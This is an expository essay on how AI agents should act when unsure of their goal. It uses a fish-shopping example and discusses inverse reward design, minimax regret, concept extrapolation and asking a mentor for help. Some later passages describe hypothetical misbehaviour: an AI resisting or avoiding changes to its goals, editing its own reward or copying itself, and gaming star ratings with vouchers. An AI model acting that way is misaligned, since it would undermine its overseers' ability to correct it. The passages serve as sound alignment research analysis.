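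Baines and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the training method, and it would be one if the 164 examples were mistakes. If the examples were accurate, they would be the only ones that distinguished the two motives, so a good learner should give them a lot of weight. Similarly, if a customer who says they buy tins for the cupboard sometimes orders fresh sprats, a shopping agent has to decide whether the stated reason is wrong or incomplete, or whether the sprats were for someone else.

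## Acting while several goals remain possible

An agent may never learn for certain why the customer buys tins, but it still has to place this week's order. A wrong belief about the customer does no harm until the agent acts on it, so the damage depends on how the agent chooses orders while it is uncertain. For example, an agent that thinks "any small fish" is the most likely goal can still order another tin of anchovies, which the customer likes under every goal the agent is considering.

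### Whether to buy the whitebait

Suppose the tins have sold out and the shop offers fresh whitebait. The agent earlier treated each purchase only as a sign of liking, which gave it probabilities of 0.22 for "tinned small fish", 0.44 for "any small fish" and 0.33 for "any fish". Whitebait is worth +1 to a customer who likes it and −4 to one who doesn't, because it makes the kitchen smell and then gets thrown away. The agent can also ask first, which is worth −0.1 to the customer because it takes time and is a bother.

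| Option | If the customer likes whitebait | If the customer doesn't | Average by the agent's beliefs | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | +1 | −4 | −0.11 | 4 |
| Buy nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ask, then buy only after a "yes" | +0.9 | −0.1 | +0.68 | 0.1 |

An agent that considers only the most likely goal expects a value of +1 from buying the whitebait, so it buys it, and this customer loses 4. An agent that averages over the goals estimates a 7/9 chance that whitebait is welcome. Buying then has an expected value of 7/9 − (4 × 2/9), or about −0.11, so the agent buys nothing. If it can ask, asking has an expected value of 7/9 − 0.1, or about 0.68, so it asks.

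Some decision rules don't use the probabilities. Under a worst-case rule, the agent picks the option whose worst result is least bad. Here it buys nothing and doesn't ask, because the customer might say no and the question would be wasted. Under a *minimax regret* rule, the agent compares each option with the best one for each goal the customer might have, then picks the option with the smallest maximum shortfall, which here is asking.

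The agent's choice depends on the stakes as well as its beliefs. With the same beliefs, an averaging agent that couldn't ask would buy the whitebait if the loss from a bad delivery were less than 3.5. One that could ask would buy without asking if the loss were less than 0.45. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected reward over several reward functions is the same as maximising their average, so it doesn't by itself make an agent cautious. In the original fish example, where unwanted fish are worth 0, an averaging agent would send whitebait every time the tins ran out.

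### Reading a written reward in context

A programmer's reward function can mislead an agent in the same way as the customer's purchases. It may lead to good behaviour wherever the programmer tried it and bad behaviour elsewhere. *Inverse reward design* therefore treats the written reward as evidence of what the programmer wants, and interprets it in the light of the setting the programmer had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that

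P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β E[w\* · φ(ξ)]).

Here w\* stands for the weights of the true reward, w̃ for the weights the programmer wrote down, and M̃ for the training setting. ξ is the behaviour that w̃ produces in that setting, and φ(ξ) lists its features. A programmer is thus more likely to write a reward that leads to behaviour in training that is good under the true reward, and a larger β means a more careful programmer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

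Suppose a programmer wrote "1 for any small fish" after testing the agent in a shop that sold only the five tins and the 75 bigger fish. In that shop, the reward leads to perfect orders whether the customer likes tinned small fish or any small fish, so it doesn't favor either goal. If the programmer had tested the agent in the full shop of 100 products, the same reward would be strong evidence for "any small fish". If β is 5 and the programmer could otherwise have written a reward for tinned small fish or one for bigger fish, they would be about 28 times as likely to write "any small fish" if that were the true goal as if the true goal were "tinned small fish".

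The exact calculation is usually too slow because it requires working out how an agent would behave under every reward the programmer might have written. One shortcut is for the agent to work out how it would behave in training under the reward the programmer did write. It then applies inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as if the programmer had demonstrated that behaviour β times.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world based on the earlier example of the designer who forgot about lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that inferred a range of possible rewards and planned for the worst of them ran into lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. The method also worked when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each square. It worked less well when the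 reward depended on a classifier trained to recognise dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier sometimes misclassified lava as a target.

In another version, two sensors had always agreed during training, but in the test one sensor identified some squares as targets while the other identified them as grass. The cautious robot avoided those squares and went to a target that both sensors recognised.

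One problem with planning for the worst case is that the agent's choice depends on which outcome is assigned a value of zero. In the whitebait table, buying nothing is worth 0 whatever the customer likes. If we instead set whitebait to 0 for every customer, buying nothing is worth −1 to someone who likes whitebait and +4 to someone who doesn't. The customers' tastes are unchanged, but the worst-case agent now buys the whitebait, because 0 is better than −1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points and got the best results by setting the average features seen in training to zero, though they expect the right choice to vary from case to case.

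*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim of such planning as low variance, meaning that an action's reward should be similar under all the plausible reward functions. Low variance can't be the only aim, because a product the customer is certain to hate also has it.

### Minimax regret

Minimax regret avoids the problem with zero because it compares options separately for each possible customer. Whichever zero we choose, buying the whitebait has a maximum regret of 4 and buying nothing has a maximum regret of 1. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) applies the rule to the whole feasible reward set. It describes a game in which the agent picks a policy and an adversary then picks the feasible reward function under which that policy has the greatest regret. The agent needs no probabilities, which helps when they are unknown,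 but a goal with a one-in-a-million chance has as much influence as a likely one.

The adversary can pick situations instead of goals, which makes regret useful for training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define the expected regret of a policy π in a game level θ as

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected total reward under the intended goal and the maximum is over all policies π′. Standard training maximises the average of V over a fixed mix of levels. As described earlier, a policy with the wrong goal can come within ε of the best average if distinguishing levels make up no more than ε of the mix. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such a policy can then fall more than βC short in use. In this formula, β is the share of distinguishing levels the agent meets after training, and C is a loss that the wrong goal can exceed in each of them.

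Their second theorem concerns *minimax expected regret*, where an adversary chooses the mix of levels that maximizes the agent's regret. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its average performance is within ε of the best possible on every later mix of the same levels. This holds because an agent that can see which level it is in could in principle act perfectly in all of them, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of this loses at most ε in any level, and so at most ε on average.

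The shopping agent in the earlier simulation favoured any small fish. It lost only 0.8% of the possible reward because just 10 of its 1,000 training orders came from the full shop. Its regret in the full shop is 0.8 out of 1, however rarely that shop appears, so training that continued until the worst-case regret fell below 0.01 would not stop with this agent.

The theorem assumes that training includes the distinguishing levels and that the reward is reliable there, conditions that would be hard to meet in a real shop. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong in rare situations, and suggest that future methods treat the goal as uncertain there. The theorem also assumes a perfect adversary, although the guarantee weakens only in proportion to the adversary's errors. In the keys and chests game, one of their training methods went wrong because its estimates of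 regret were poor.

### Choosing a goal later

An agent can also wait to see a new situation before choosing between goals. *Concept extrapolation* means extending concepts learned in training to new environments. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) apply it to CoinRun, a game in which agents had learned to run right instead of collecting the coin.

Their agent first trained on levels with the coin at the end, then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without reward. An algorithm called ACE compared these levels with the training data and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two. For another agent, a person looked at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and picked the correct reward, which the agent then practised with.

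| Agent | Levels in which it got a moved coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Prudent, no human choice | 65.42% |
| Candidate chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The standard agent hardly beat random jumping, so it probably picked up most of its coins in passing. The prudent agent did better with no new information about the goal. The best agent needed only one small piece of extra information, a person's choice between two pictures. Armstrong and colleagues present the challenge as solved, which seems too strong because the best agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. They give no score for an agent trained with the true reward on the same levels, so it is hard to tell how many of those misses came from the wrong goal rather than from monsters and lava.

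Two of the five authors, including Armstrong, worked at Aligned AI, the company that developed ACE and keeps the algorithm proprietary. Kahn (2023) reported in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI* that a patent was pending and the company had just raised $730,000 from investors. The company therefore had a commercial interest in the result, and outsiders can't easily check how ACE found the two candidates.

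Averaging the candidate goals works well in CoinRun because the agent can satisfy both by picking up the coin and then running to the end. The fish agent could also satisfy both of its candidate goals, "tinned small fish" and "any small fish", by ordering tins while they were in stock. Once the tins sold out, no order would satisfy both, and the agent would need the person to choose.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is less hopeful about extending concepts such as "human flourishing" or "helpfulness" to very unfamiliar situations. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith, which fits some of what we mean by helpfulness and conflicts with the rest. People settle such cases partly by consulting their own feelings, and Byrnes expects an AI without those feelings could make blatant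 mistakes. One reader objected, much as one of Armstrong's readers did, that language models already learn moral intuitions from human writing.

### The cost of caution

Every cautious rule sacrifices some good outcomes. The worst-case agent would never send whitebait to a customer who loves it, even though it believes 7 in 9 customers do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their cautious robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava if it had seen neither before. They suggest using the robot's uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

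Training can also make an agent cautious without anyone intending it. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help build houses in a world based on the game *Minecraft*. Only the human player knew which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs was the goal. Each correct block earned both players a point, and each wrong one lost a point. With a standard learning algorithm, the assistant learned to build little or nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and lost points. Even a carefully tuned version built only 7% of the house.

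Laidlaw and colleagues got much better results by separating prediction from action. Their assistant predicts the design and the human's next moves, then searches for a plan that does well given its uncertainty. It built 27% of the house and cut the simulated human's actions from 200 to 158, while the share of the house completed rose from 71% to 80%. Real people also needed fewer actions with its help. When the assistant built some walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

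So an agent can be very unsure of the goal and still be useful. But this assistant had two advantages over the fish agent. A misplaced block loses only one point and is easy to remove, while the penalty for a bad delivery is four times the reward for a good one. The test houses also came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant had a good idea of what people might want to build.

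### When the true goal is missing

None of these rules helps if the agent has left the true goal off its list. The agent whose catalogue omits packaging, for example, considers only "any small fish" and "any fish". Under both goals the customer likes whitebait, so buying it has the best average, the best worst case and no regret. The agent therefore buys it without asking, whichever rule it uses.

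Inverse reward design has the same weakness. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent rewards as weighted sums of features, and warn that the method will do badly if no such sum comes close to the true reward. For example, if the robot saw each terrain only as a mixture of red, green and blue, perhaps no set of weights would rank the terrains correctly.

The agent can protect itself a little by reserving some probability for goals it hasn't thought of. Suppose it sets aside 10% and assumes that under an unknown goal the customer is as likely to dislike whitebait as to like it. The chance of an unwelcome delivery is then 5%, and the expected loss is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. That is more than the 0.1 it loses by asking, so the agent asks and discovers its mistake. But a worst-case agent with the same reserve would refuse everything except the two familiar tins, because an unknown goal could make any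 other product unwelcome.

### Learning from a wrong order

Byrnes argues that goal misgeneralization usually corrects itself in an agent that keeps learning. If a misgeneralized goal makes some new action look attractive, the agent tries it, gets a low reward, and stops wanting to do it. The fish agent would buy whitebait, receive one star and drop both broad goals, so the customer would have one bad supper instead of years of them.

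A trial purchase can be sensible even though it is worth −0.11 on average in the first week, because the agent learns whether to buy whitebait again. If the tins are still missing in the second week, the trial is worth about −0.11 + 0.78 = 0.67 over the two weeks. Asking would be better, at about 1.46.

The argument applies only to agents that keep learning from rewards while they work, which excludes an agent whose training has ended, such as the one that kept following a bad guide while it lost points. The feedback also has to concern what the agent is wrong about. Critics note that ordinary rewards would hardly ever correct an agent's views on remote questions, such as whether a mind made of software can matter morally.

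One of Byrnes's two exceptions is for irreversible actions, such as an agent editing its own reward function or copying itself elsewhere. In the shop, the equivalent is a delivery to a customer with a severe allergy. If a bad delivery loses 1,000 instead of 4, the trial is worth about −221, and no later order can make up for the loss.

The other exception is situations the agent avoids. If the agent wrongly believes that the customer hates all fresh fish, it will never order any and never learn otherwise. An agent with enough foresight might also avoid situations on purpose, which Byrnes calls *deliberate incomplete exploration*. For example, Byrnes has never smoked, so as not to start wanting cigarettes. An AI could likewise avoid experiences that would change its goals, which is a problem if those goals are wrong.

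Byrnes expects advanced AI systems to resist such changes by default. Someone leading a campaign against nuclear weapons would refuse a drug that left them content with the world as it is, because the campaign would then fail. But Byrnes doesn't think this resistance is inevitable, since people often welcome the ways their desires change with age.

Further learning can also be risky. If the fish agent's reward is the star rating, more training could teach it to offer vouchers in exchange for five-star ratings. Byrnes describes a trade-off in which an agent keeps its misgeneralized goals if it stops updating too early, but learns to exploit every flaw in its reward if it keeps updating.

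### Asking when mistakes are permanent

Trial and error can't guarantee a good result when actions are irreversible. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give the example of a choice between two unmarked actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that can only tell them apart by trying one may be stuck with low reward. Plaut and colleagues note that most guarantees in learning theory avoid such cases by assuming that an agent can recover from any error.

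Their solution is a mentor who shows the agent what to do when asked. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in general an agent must either ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. It also proves that if an agent could learn the mentor's way of acting in a world without catastrophes, it can learn it safely in a world with them, while asking less and less often. The 2025 paper extends this to agents that have to earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe.

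The agent asks when a situation is unlike anything it has seen, so it needs a good measure of similarity. An agent that compared fish by size would treat fresh whitebait as familiar after buying tinned sardines, and wouldn't ask. The guarantee also takes effect slowly when situations differ in many ways. If *n* numbers describe a situation, the bound on total losses grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps. Halving the guaranteed average loss takes 16 times as many steps when *n* is 1, and about 4 million times as many when *n* is 10. Real agents may learn faster than this bound suggests.

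### Stakes that grow with the agent's reach

As de Font-Reaulx argues, an agent that controls more outcomes needs accurate values for more of them. It also has to be surer of those values when a mistake would do more harm.

The whitebait calculation shows that the confidence needed to act without asking rises with the possible loss. If asking a question means a loss of *c* and a bad outcome means a loss of *L*, an averaging agent that would otherwise buy should act without asking only if the chance of a bad outcome is below *c*/*L*. For a single pack of whitebait, the limit is 0.1/4, or 1 in 40. If the agent orders for a whole chain of canteens, where a mistake means a loss of 4,000 and a question still means a loss of 0.1, the limit is 1 in 40,000. An agent that may have left the true goal off its list has no good reason to trust its own estimate of so small a chance.

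A spending limit would keep the canteens' losses small, but it wouldn't improve the agent's beliefs. Letting the agent reorder only the two familiar tins would be even safer, but the customer would then have to do the rest of the shopping.
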